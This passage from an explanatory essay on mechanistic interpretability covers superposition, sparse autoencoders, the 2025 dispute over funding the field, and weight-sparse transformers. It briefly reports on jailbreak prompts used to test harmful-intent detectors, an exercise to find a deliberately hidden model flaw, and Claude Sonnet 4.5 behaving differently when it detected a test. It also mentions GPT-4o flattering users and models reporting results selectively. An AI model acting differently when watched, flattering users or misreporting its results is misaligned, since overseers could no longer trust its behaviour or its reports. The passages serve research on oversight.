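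So packing can save a lot of width. But the lower bound applies to a design that must be able to compute any list, and one particular list may need much less. The bound therefore doesn't prove that any given trained network had to pack.

A construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) shows how features can share neurons. Each neuron receives a random selection of yes/no features and a bias of −1, so it is active only when at least two of those features are on. To check whether features A and B are both on, we average the outputs of the neurons that receive both. Other pairs can also activate those neurons, but if few features are on, this happens rarely enough for the average to be reliable.

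According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Hänni and colleagues also showed how a network of width d could emulate sparse logic circuits of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten thousand neurons could then emulate a million gates in parallel. But the omitted factors can be huge. One width in the same work includes the eighth power of a logarithm, which Shi and colleagues put at about 25 billion for a million features. These results describe what happens as networks grow without limit, so they give little guidance about practical sizes.

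They also don't show that training will find such solutions. In a 2025 experiment, Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 rare features. The loss was lower than if the network had computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, which suggested that individual neurons were helping to compute more than one feature. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the network's target, and found that it disappeared when they removed the mixing.

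In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then changed the loss from squared error to the fourth power of the error. With squared error and no mixing, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron handled ten to twelve features. The best baseline in which features did not share neurons had about 26 times this network's loss.

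The power to which errors are raised can change whether dropping features or spreading the error is better. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on 50 features and none on the other 50, or an error of 0.75 on all 100. With squared errors, the totals are 50 and about 56, so dropping half the features is better. With fourth powers, the totals are 50 and about 32, so spreading the error is better.

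In this network, the choice of loss function determined whether features shared neurons. A network with fewer neurons than features may have dropped some features, as this one did under squared error. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) likewise cautions that several mechanisms are consistent with a width far below the number of features, so counting dimensions can't establish that a layer computes in superposition.

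### Mixed neurons without a shortage of room

Neurons can also mix features when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, which Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call incidental polysemanticity. In Shi and colleagues' small models, which had at least as many neurons as features, the random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for two features. Noise, or a training penalty that encouraged sparse activity, could then keep both features on that neuron.

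Such accidents would be common even in a wide layer. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron. With 10,000 neurons, the expected number of pairs would still be about 0.5. This kind of mixing saves no space, so it is contingent.

The choice of axes can also make neurons look mixed. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back gives each feature its own neuron again.

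Training choices can reduce the mixing of features within neurons in small models. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger reported in 2022 that their toy networks had several solutions with similar loss, some with far more single-feature neurons than others. They could steer training towards these more readable solutions. More recently, Kong and colleagues split neurons into several sparser ones without increasing the number of nonzero weights. This reduced measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy on logical tasks, though random splits worked almost as well as carefully chosen ones.

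Researchers at Anthropic tried a different activation function in language models in 2022. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by a share that depends on the inputs to the whole layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

With SoLU, if four neurons have inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first outputs about 3.8. If all four have an input of 4, each outputs only 1. SoLU therefore weakens a feature spread over many neurons, while a feature with its own neuron keeps most of its strength. In blinded tests, people could find a plausible meaning for more of the neurons in SoLU models, with little or no loss of performance.

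But the models performed well only with an extra step that rescaled the layer's output. This step could amplify small activations again, and the researchers found signs that some features were still spread across many neurons at low strength. SoLU had made part of the layer easier to interpret while making other features harder to find.

Polysemantic neurons may therefore come from a shortage of dimensions, from accidents of training or from the choice of axes. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each contributes in a large trained model. Without that measurement, we can't treat every polysemantic neuron as evidence that the network was short of dimensions.

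### Unpacking features after training

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the packing in a finished network. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Each column of D is the direction of one dictionary entry, and z gives the strength of each entry. U, b and c are also learned. In the basic version, training minimises

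‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries or large strengths. The number λ sets the balance between them. The columns of D have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the second term just by shrinking z and enlarging D. For the pentagon, a good dictionary would have five entries and would describe the activations (0.31, 0.95) as feature 2 alone.

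The method needs no list of features in advance, and researchers have applied it to large commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a dictionary of 34 million entries, about 12 million of which were active. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and entries can duplicate or split features, so the number of active entries is not a count of the model's features.

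Board games provide a better test, since we know what some of the features should be. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on a transformer that had learned to predict chess moves, and scored how well individual entries matched properties of the board. The best dictionary scored 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries from an untrained transformer and 0.98 for simple classifiers trained on the correct answers. The dictionaries recovered real information about the board, but much less than the network contained.

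The penalty on strengths can distort the features. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, one entry was active for words beginning with S, but not for "short". Another entry, specific to that word, carried the information about its first letter instead. The penalty is smaller when one entry is active rather than two, and the reconstruction can be equally good. Someone who looked only at the words that activated the first entry would conclude that it detected an initial S and would miss the exception.

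A different design requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest. In one test, it explained two percentage points less of the variance but cut the rate of such errors from 0.49 to 0.05, so these errors, at least, result partly from engineering choices.

### What the dictionaries leave out

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which could leave as much as a third unexplained. Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the unexplained share in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where n is the number of dictionary entries:

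unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

By this formula, a dictionary of 16,000 entries leaves about 31% unexplained, one of a million entries leaves about 22%, and no dictionary leaves less than 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation for one method on one layer, so it may reflect the limits of sparse autoencoders more than a limit on what can be explained.

The missing part can matter. When Marks and colleagues removed the reconstruction errors for the main stream of activations from their explanation of a model, the explanation's performance collapsed. But the percentage of variance doesn't measure how much of the missing part matters. In another study, an ordinary dictionary used 593 entries for one cluster around a direction that barely affected the output after the first token, while a dictionary trained partly to preserve the model's output used two.

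Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic quoted in Hyperdimensional, has raised the possibility that most features are a kind of "dark matter", too rare to recover "barring significant breakthroughs". Researchers often train a dictionary on about 500 million tokens. A feature that appears on average once in a billion tokens has about a 60% chance of being absent from that sample. More data would help, and a method that started from the network's weights might not need the feature to appear in the sample.

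Different training runs can also produce different dictionaries. Leask and colleagues (2025) compared two dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. For 94% of the entries in one, the other had an entry within about 46 degrees, a fairly loose match. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the entries that recur between runs carry most of the useful information. The others mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns, although together they covered similar regions of the activation space in each run. Some of the variation between runs may therefore reflect a choice between equivalent descriptions, like a choice of axes.

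The training objective can favour features that don't exist. Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated artificial data with two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 entries scored better on the objective than the best dictionary of two.

Convincing labels don't show that a dictionary has learned meaningful directions either. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the directions in some dictionaries at or near their random starting values. On a test of how well written descriptions predict when an entry is active, these dictionaries scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Other tests do distinguish the two kinds. In a small language model's circuit for keeping track of names, dictionaries with random directions gave much worse control over the output than trained ones.

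### The position in 2026

Shi and colleagues revisited the open questions that researchers had posed in 2022 and 2025. Dictionary learning runs on the largest models, but it doesn't reliably return the directions a network uses, and nobody has established a correct dictionary size. Google DeepMind had cut back its work on sparse autoencoders by then. The negative findings apply to the methods and settings that researchers have studied, and don't rule out a better way to recover the features.

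Even with a perfect dictionary, some of the apparent connections between overlapping features would be accidental, a problem Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. In the pentagon, for instance, feature 1 has a connection of strength 0.31 to the output for feature 2, though the two features are unrelated. We can check whether a connection matters for one input, but to explain the whole network we have to separate the accidental connections from the useful ones across all inputs. Olah and colleagues regard this as a central obstacle to such explanations, though their note is informal and its findings are preliminary. A network that never packed its features would not have this problem, which is one reason to try training networks with mostly zero weights.

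## What interpretability costs, and the 2025 dispute over funding it

Separating the accidental connections in a network from the useful ones takes a lot of work, as does almost every other step in explaining a finished model. Some researchers think networks remain opaque mainly because this work is expensive and AI companies have given it low priority, and that more people and computers would therefore reduce the opacity. The available figures allow a partial test of this view.

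### The price of one behaviour

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. They examined only how the model finds the letter (A, B, C or D) that goes with the right answer, not how it knows that answer. A smaller and cheaper model would not have worked, because a version with 7 billion weights picked the right letter 26% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 68% for the large version.

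Finding the parts involved was fairly easy. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with a block of neurons and 64 attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, for a total of 5,200 parts. Apart from a rescaling step, the model's score for each letter is the sum of these parts' contributions, so one forward pass gives the direct contribution of every part. Over 128 questions, 45 parts supplied 80% of the positive contributions. As a check, the researchers ran the model on one question but replaced the outputs of those 45 parts with outputs recorded on another question. The model then mostly chose the correct letter for the other question.

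It was harder to work out what the parts were doing. Some of the heads attended to the letter beside the right answer and copied it. Lieberum and colleagues could reduce the information each of these heads used to choose a letter to three dimensions without hurting the head's performance, and they guessed that this information represented "nth item in a list". The guess held when they changed the punctuation between the answers or removed the prompt's opening sentence. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so part of what the heads used was specific to the usual four letters.

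Lieberum and colleagues called this kind of manual work "very labor intensive". Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), estimated that it took months. In that time, a skilled team partly explained the last few steps of one narrow behaviour.

Better tools have since made some explanations quicker. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a method of circuit tracing, which draws a graph of the features that led to a model's output on a single prompt. They reported that it gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, say three hours, each satisfying account takes about twelve hours. That is much less than several months, but the graph covers only one prompt, while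 the Chinchilla study covered a behaviour across many questions.

### The computing bill

Sparse autoencoders replace some of this labour with computing. A team trains a dictionary of features once and can then often find a relevant one with only a handful of prompts. But the Anthropic researchers who built the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet thought they were quite likely still orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their current methods would take much more computing than training the model had. They called this untenable and concluded that the field needed more efficient algorithms.

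Spending more on the same method might achieve little. If the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted holds for much larger dictionaries, about a fifth of the activations would remain unexplained however large the dictionaries became.

Engineering shortcuts also slowed the work. According to Anthropic's account of the engineering, the team shuffled the training data for its dictionaries with a system that was quicker to build than one that could handle petabytes. The system split the work into several jobs, each of which read all the data. With 100 terabytes of data, which the team had by its first large dictionary study, fifty such jobs would read 5,000 terabytes in total. Shuffling at first took hours and later took days. Better software could remove this delay, which has nothing to do with how hard networks are to understand.

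### DeepMind tests its dictionaries

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had invested heavily in them but could not check whether the features they found matched a model's true features, since nobody has a list of those. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested the autoencoders on the practical task of using Gemma 2 9B's activations to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose.

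They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked how many words it had. They used another 3,850 prompts, with different jailbreaks and different harmless requests, to test whether the detectors still worked in new conditions.

The simplest detector was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fitted weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total passes a threshold. The alternative applied the same calculation to a few dictionary entries instead of the raw activations. Smith and colleagues expected the alternative to do better on the new prompts, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful entries has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns.

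They found the opposite. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, meaning it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt about 999 times in 1,000. No single dictionary entry could fit even the training prompts. About twenty entries together could, but they did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. It scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts, so the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information.

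The dictionaries did help reveal a flaw in the data. An entry for question marks separated the two kinds of prompt very well, because in an early version of the data only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could spot such accidental patterns about as well.

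Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the harmful-intent test shows. He thought that even a perfect dictionary, with every feature present and understandable, might not produce detectors that work better in new conditions. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the test was only one of several reasons for the decision. The others were that other practical uses had failed, the dictionaries had many known defects, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived.

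Marks was right about the test's bearing on opacity. A linear probe can detect a harmful purpose almost perfectly without showing how the model represents that purpose or what it does with the information. The probe classified better, but the test didn't require either method to explain the network. The lost information is more relevant because it shows that this dictionary described the activations incompletely. Smith and colleagues could not say why. Harmful purpose may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or it may be a simple combination that the dictionary failed to learn. They wrote that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems with sparse autoencoders from fixable ones.

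### Amodei's case for more effort

The following month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that researchers could learn to see inside AI systems and were on the right track, but might finish too late because the systems were improving so fast. He urged other companies to put more resources into the problem and academics to work on it. He also said that Anthropic would try to make money from interpretability, so he had a commercial interest in the field as well as inside knowledge of it.

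Amodei's case rested on recent progress. Circuit tracing had shown, for example, how a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. He also described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several found it, some with help from interpretability tools. The result is real but modest, because an ordinary search by meaning also worked well in that exercise, as Marks later pointed out.

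Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, out of perhaps a billion or more in even a small model. The first number appears to be the size of the dictionary, which is not a count of features. The second is a guess, and the team that built the dictionary had said it had no estimate. If the guess is right and every feature has a written description that takes a minute to read, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 8,000 years to read them all. A rich industry could pay 8,000 people for a year, so the amount of reading alone would not make the opacity permanent. But the readers still wouldn't know how the features worked together.

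His stated goal was also more limited: something like a medical scan that would reliably detect most problems in a model without fully explaining how the model works.

### The reply from complex systems

On 15 May, Hendrycks and Hiscott answered that the returns from more than a decade of work on mechanistic interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent", and that the field should get fewer resources. They pointed to problems with several methods. Images designed to activate a single neuron often looked strange, and many neurons responded to unrelated things. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, barely changed in a 2020 study when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they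 used a different dataset. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cited the Chinchilla study and DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders.

Hendrycks and Hiscott thought the failures had a common cause. A large network is a complex system, with huge numbers of weakly connected parts, and scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the air, and psychologists don't add up every neuron's contribution to a decision. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended starting from the top with representation engineering. This method looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. They reported using it to make models more honest and harder to attack.

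If this argument is right, it counts against explaining networks neuron by neuron, but it doesn't rule out other usable explanations. Meteorologists explain storms in terms of pressure, temperature and wind, without tracking molecules. Similarly, if honesty corresponds to a pattern that researchers can find and adjust, then changing the method has let them explain a little of how the model works.

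The two approaches are also more alike than the essay suggests, since a sparse autoencoder is also used to find patterns across many neurons. The main difference is that representation engineering starts from concepts people have chosen, which a sparse autoencoder doesn't need. Representation engineering will therefore struggle to find concepts nobody thought of.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argued that models often keep most of their behaviour when whole layers are removed, so we can't learn much from individual components. Results from Chinchilla partly support this. The two parts with the largest direct contributions had much less effect when Lieberum and colleagues replaced them one at a time, perhaps because later parts of the model compensated. But this is a reason to test parts in groups, as the researchers did with all 45, rather than a reason to dismiss them.

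### What failure and scarcity can prove

Past failures to interpret neural networks are evidence that the task is impossible only if every future method will share the cause of those failures. The known causes are more specific. Single neurons were a poor unit of explanation because so many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, and the feature dictionaries meant to replace them had other defects.

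A test on artificial data suggests that at least some of the blame lies with the dictionaries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which the true features were known in advance. Three out of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of them, although the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. These designs failed on data that did have a complete explanation in terms of features, so their failures on real models can't show that real models lack one. (Real models might lack one all the same. Smith and colleagues doubt that there is a single set of "true concepts" to find.)

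The record is also better than "roughly nonexistent" if we count uses beyond safety. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) pointed out that Zeiler and Fergus built a better image classifier in 2013 by using their method to look inside an existing one. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for another family of language models. On safety, Potts largely agreed with the critics and wrote that he still had no success story to point to. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its answers and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for the behavior.

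Potts replied to people who think interpretability is impossible that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. Biologists, he noted, aren't deterred from studying those. But the weights are what need explaining, and engineers did not design them. His point about determinism is stronger, because researchers can repeat any experiment on a network exactly, which biologists can't do with a living animal. That makes research cheaper, but it doesn't guarantee that a compact explanation exists.

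The opposite inference, that the problem is solvable because it has received little funding, is no stronger. Many unsolved problems have received little money, and some would remain unsolved with much more. It is also unclear how low the funding is. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described mechanistic interpretability as "a small field, although growing quite quickly". Amodei said only that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had some efforts of this kind, and Hendrycks and Hiscott said that companies and institutes had spent millions of dollars over a decade and a half. Neither essay gives the total number of people or amount of money involved, or compares either with what the industry spends on making models more capable. Amodei's claim that the field needs more therefore depends on how much good additional money would do, and he offered recent progress as evidence that it would help.

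How researchers divide the money also matters. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders. Interpretability as a whole could be underfunded even if one popular method gets too much money. In that case, a larger budget would help only if some of it went to other ideas.

### Buying less explanation

In 2025, Smith and colleagues distinguished ambitious interpretability research, which seeks the true units of a model's computation, from pragmatic research, which accepts a rough account if it is useful. By 2026, pragmatic research had become a recognised approach of its own. Barez and colleagues describe pragmatic researchers as picking a measurable task related to safety and using whatever works, including methods that don't involve looking inside the model.

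In work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the model behaved differently when a prompt contained signs of a test, which made the results of safety tests harder to trust. Researchers found a direction in its activations that suppressed this difference, and could then see how the model behaved without the difference. They did not fully explain how the model recognises a test, but they didn't need to for this purpose, and they avoided most of the cost of doing so.

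Supporters of the ambitious aim reply that a partial account can't rule out a hidden failure. They set a higher standard, that a circuit be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it explains, and propose to start with looser tests and tighten them as methods improve. So far, their results come mainly from small, controlled settings. Barez and colleagues note that detailed analysis of the largest models takes substantial resources and is sometimes intractable, and that it is unclear whether the small-scale results will carry over to them.

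The pragmatic turn is a sensible response to high costs, but it is weak evidence that complete explanations are impossible, because researchers would make the same choice if complete explanations were possible but too expensive. It does show that researchers can answer some questions about a model at an affordable cost while most of its computation stays opaque.

### Explanations written by machines

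The obvious way to cut labour costs is to have AI systems do the work. Usually, a language model reads passages that strongly activate a dictionary entry and writes a description, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". Another model uses only the description to predict how active the entry will be on new passages. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the description's score. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have recently extended automation from finding a circuit's parts to trying to explain what the circuit does.

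Automation has clearly made descriptions cheaper, because no team could write millions of them by hand. It is harder to tell whether reliable explanations have become cheaper. Dictionaries with random directions did almost as well as trained ones on a test of this kind, so a high score doesn't mean the entries are the directions the model uses.

Smith and colleagues explain another way an average score can mislead. Suppose a dictionary has 990 entries that are each active on one token in 10,000 and have perfect descriptions, plus ten that are each active on half of all tokens and that nobody can describe. The average score is 0.99. If we weight each entry by how often it is active, the score falls to 0.02, because the ten undescribed entries account for almost all the activity on a typical token.

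People therefore still have to check the automated descriptions. Barez and colleagues warn that a program can repeat the same mistake across every feature it describes, and that language models may report favourable results selectively. Among other safeguards, they suggest that experts review a random sample of perhaps 5% of the descriptions. For the 12 million active entries in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, that would be 600,000 descriptions. At a minute each, the review would take one person about five working years, and a minute is hardly enough to test whether an entry affects the model in the way its description implies. Other programs can run such tests, but they will miss the first program's mistakes if they have the same weaknesses.

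## Networks trained to be readable, 2025–2026

People would have fewer descriptions to check if networks were easier to read to begin with. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI described language models trained with that aim in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron kept only a few connections. This constraint, called weight sparsity, made the models easier to read but also far more expensive.

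### One weight in a thousand

The models are small transformers that predict the next token in Python code. After every training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. With a limit of two weights, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.7 would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The next step still calculates an adjustment for every weight, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if its adjustment is large enough to place it among the largest. Training begins with a dense network, one with no forced zeros, and usually tightens the limit over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

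The limit on nonzero weights discourages unnecessary connections. The two-neuron network for distance has six weights, and the four-neuron version with the cancelling pair has twelve. Both have the same ordinary loss, but a limit of six nonzero weights rules out the larger network. In a dense model, a neuron with 8,000 inputs has 8,000 incoming weights, but if only one in 1,000 is nonzero, it has about eight. Spreading a concept over many neurons then leaves fewer connections for the model's other computations.

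Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A program learned which nodes to keep, with penalties for errors and size. It froze every discarded node at its average activation, and the remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

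A sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted Python about equally well. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved the model's performance on that circuit's task, while freezing only the circuit severely reduced it. The setting was favourable, though, because other language models had generated the training code, and some of it was deliberately simple and repetitive.

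### Quotation marks and brackets

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In an early layer, one neuron is positive on an opening quotation mark, single or double, so it detects quotation marks. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one, so it records the type. A later attention head uses the first neuron to score every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and copies the weighted average of the second neuron's values at those tokens.

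Suppose, for illustration, that the opening mark gets a score of 6 and 20 other tokens get 0. The mark's share of the attention is e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95%. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about 0.95 or −0.95, and the sign determines which mark the model writes. The explanation covers all the strings in the task, and a person can follow it in a minute.

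The circuit doesn't cover everything these parts do. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary Python code.

The second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head gives every token about the same share, so it averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text. A later head treats a high average as a nested list and a low one as a flat list. This is a poor way to count, because an average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. With a threshold of 0.07, for example, it would work like this:

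| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Closes with | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | ] | Yes |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] | Yes |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | ]] | No |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | No |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of failure from the circuit, then produced them in the model. The full model, with nothing frozen, failed on long nested lists as predicted. Dense models of similar ability also failed on these lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way, though nobody traced their circuits.

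This is the best evidence in the study, because the explanation predicted mistakes on inputs that weren't used to find it. However, the researchers simplified the drawing by removing some redundant parts by hand and rescaling others to compensate. They also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 edges. They doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

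In the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its value. A second head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues call this circuit only partly interpretable. For harder tasks, they found concepts still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful to a model.

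### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit can do a task by a different method than the full model uses. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, though the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks.

Drori then used the pruning program to search for a circuit that could do an absurd task, which was to follow a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about ten nodes. By choosing what to freeze, the program had assembled a behaviour out of parts that did something else in the full model. Switching off half of the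 cancelling pair in the four-neuron distance network had a similar effect.

In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "her". The full model was right 89% of the time when the two names had opposite genders and 81% when they had the same gender. Drori pruned it 100 times using only opposite-gender sentences. Many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. That rule fails whenever the genders match, so the full model can't have been relying on it.

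Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The method also differed slightly from OpenAI's because it set discarded nodes to zero instead of to their average value. Drori thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun. The 16-fold reduction in circuit size therefore partly reflects what a pruning program can assemble, and the successful predictions about brackets are stronger evidence of readability.

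Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when each weight matters, without using circuits. Their program sets one weight to zero and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short rules that might describe those tokens, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

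To test a rule, the program restores the weight only where the rule applies. This has to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else may recover no more than 25%. A rule that applies to more than half of all tokens doesn't count. The strictest test also required the rule to work reliably on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Weights with a rule that fits the original text | Weights with a reliable rule |
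| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that most parameters of the sparse models have an explanation, but they include the zeros, which make up about 99% of OpenAI's model and need no explanation.

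The study is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights more readable, but most of the nonzero weights remain unexplained. Some may have a role that the rules can't express, since the rules refer only to nearby tokens and not to meaning. Even a successful rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues compared their models on capability, measured by how well they predict Python code, and interpretability, measured by circuit size. The best combinations form a frontier, along which a model can improve on one measure only by getting worse on the other. Among models of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less well.

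When the researchers made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted better and its circuits shrank. The trade-off between capability and readability is therefore not fixed, at least over the sizes tested. One reason for the improvement is that a larger model offers more choice about which connections to keep, so the pattern of connections can hold more of what the model has learned. Specifying which million weights are nonzero takes about 4.7 million bits if there are ten million to choose from, and about 11.4 million bits if there are a billion.

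The larger models take more computing to run, though, and sparse models already need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability. Leo Gao, the lead author, called this a "terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. The team also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in 2026.

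The team hopes to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations at about six per weight per token. If the same penalty applied at that size, training a sparse equivalent would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, at their full speed for dense arithmetic, would need five weeks to a year to do this. A rich company could afford that for research, but applying the same penalty to its largest current model would be too expensive.

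Some of the penalty comes from methods that could improve. Many neurons stop working during training, and the training software was unsuited to routines that skip zeros. Even with such routines, each step would still have to calculate adjustments for all the zero weights to find out which should become nonzero again, and the standard training algorithm keeps running averages for every weight. Gao and colleagues think these problems are tractable.

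They are less hopeful about the chips themselves.

### What a chip can and can't change

An H100 chip multiplies matrices by moving solid rectangular blocks of numbers from its main memory to a small, fast memory, then feeding them to circuits called tensor cores. According to Gao and colleagues, the tensor cores do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion. If nonzero weights are scattered at random, the chip must either multiply the zeros too or use the slower circuits.

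Computing without the tensor cores is about 16 times slower, so skipping the zero weights can save time only if fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that this was faster only below 1%, presumably because scattered numbers also take longer to fetch.

They argue that no chip design could close the gap completely. In a dense multiplier grid, each unit passes numbers to its neighbours, so the wires are short and every number fetched from memory gets used many times. With scattered weights, any input may have to reach any multiplier, and that wiring takes up space.

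A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a square chip must be able to send n numbers from its left half to its right half in any arrangement. Up to n wires may have to cross the middle, so the chip's side must grow in proportion to n, and its area in proportion to n². The number of multipliers that a dense grid of that area could hold also grows in proportion to n². Stacking the wires in layers reduces the area they need, but the number of layers would have to keep increasing to stop the area from growing this way.

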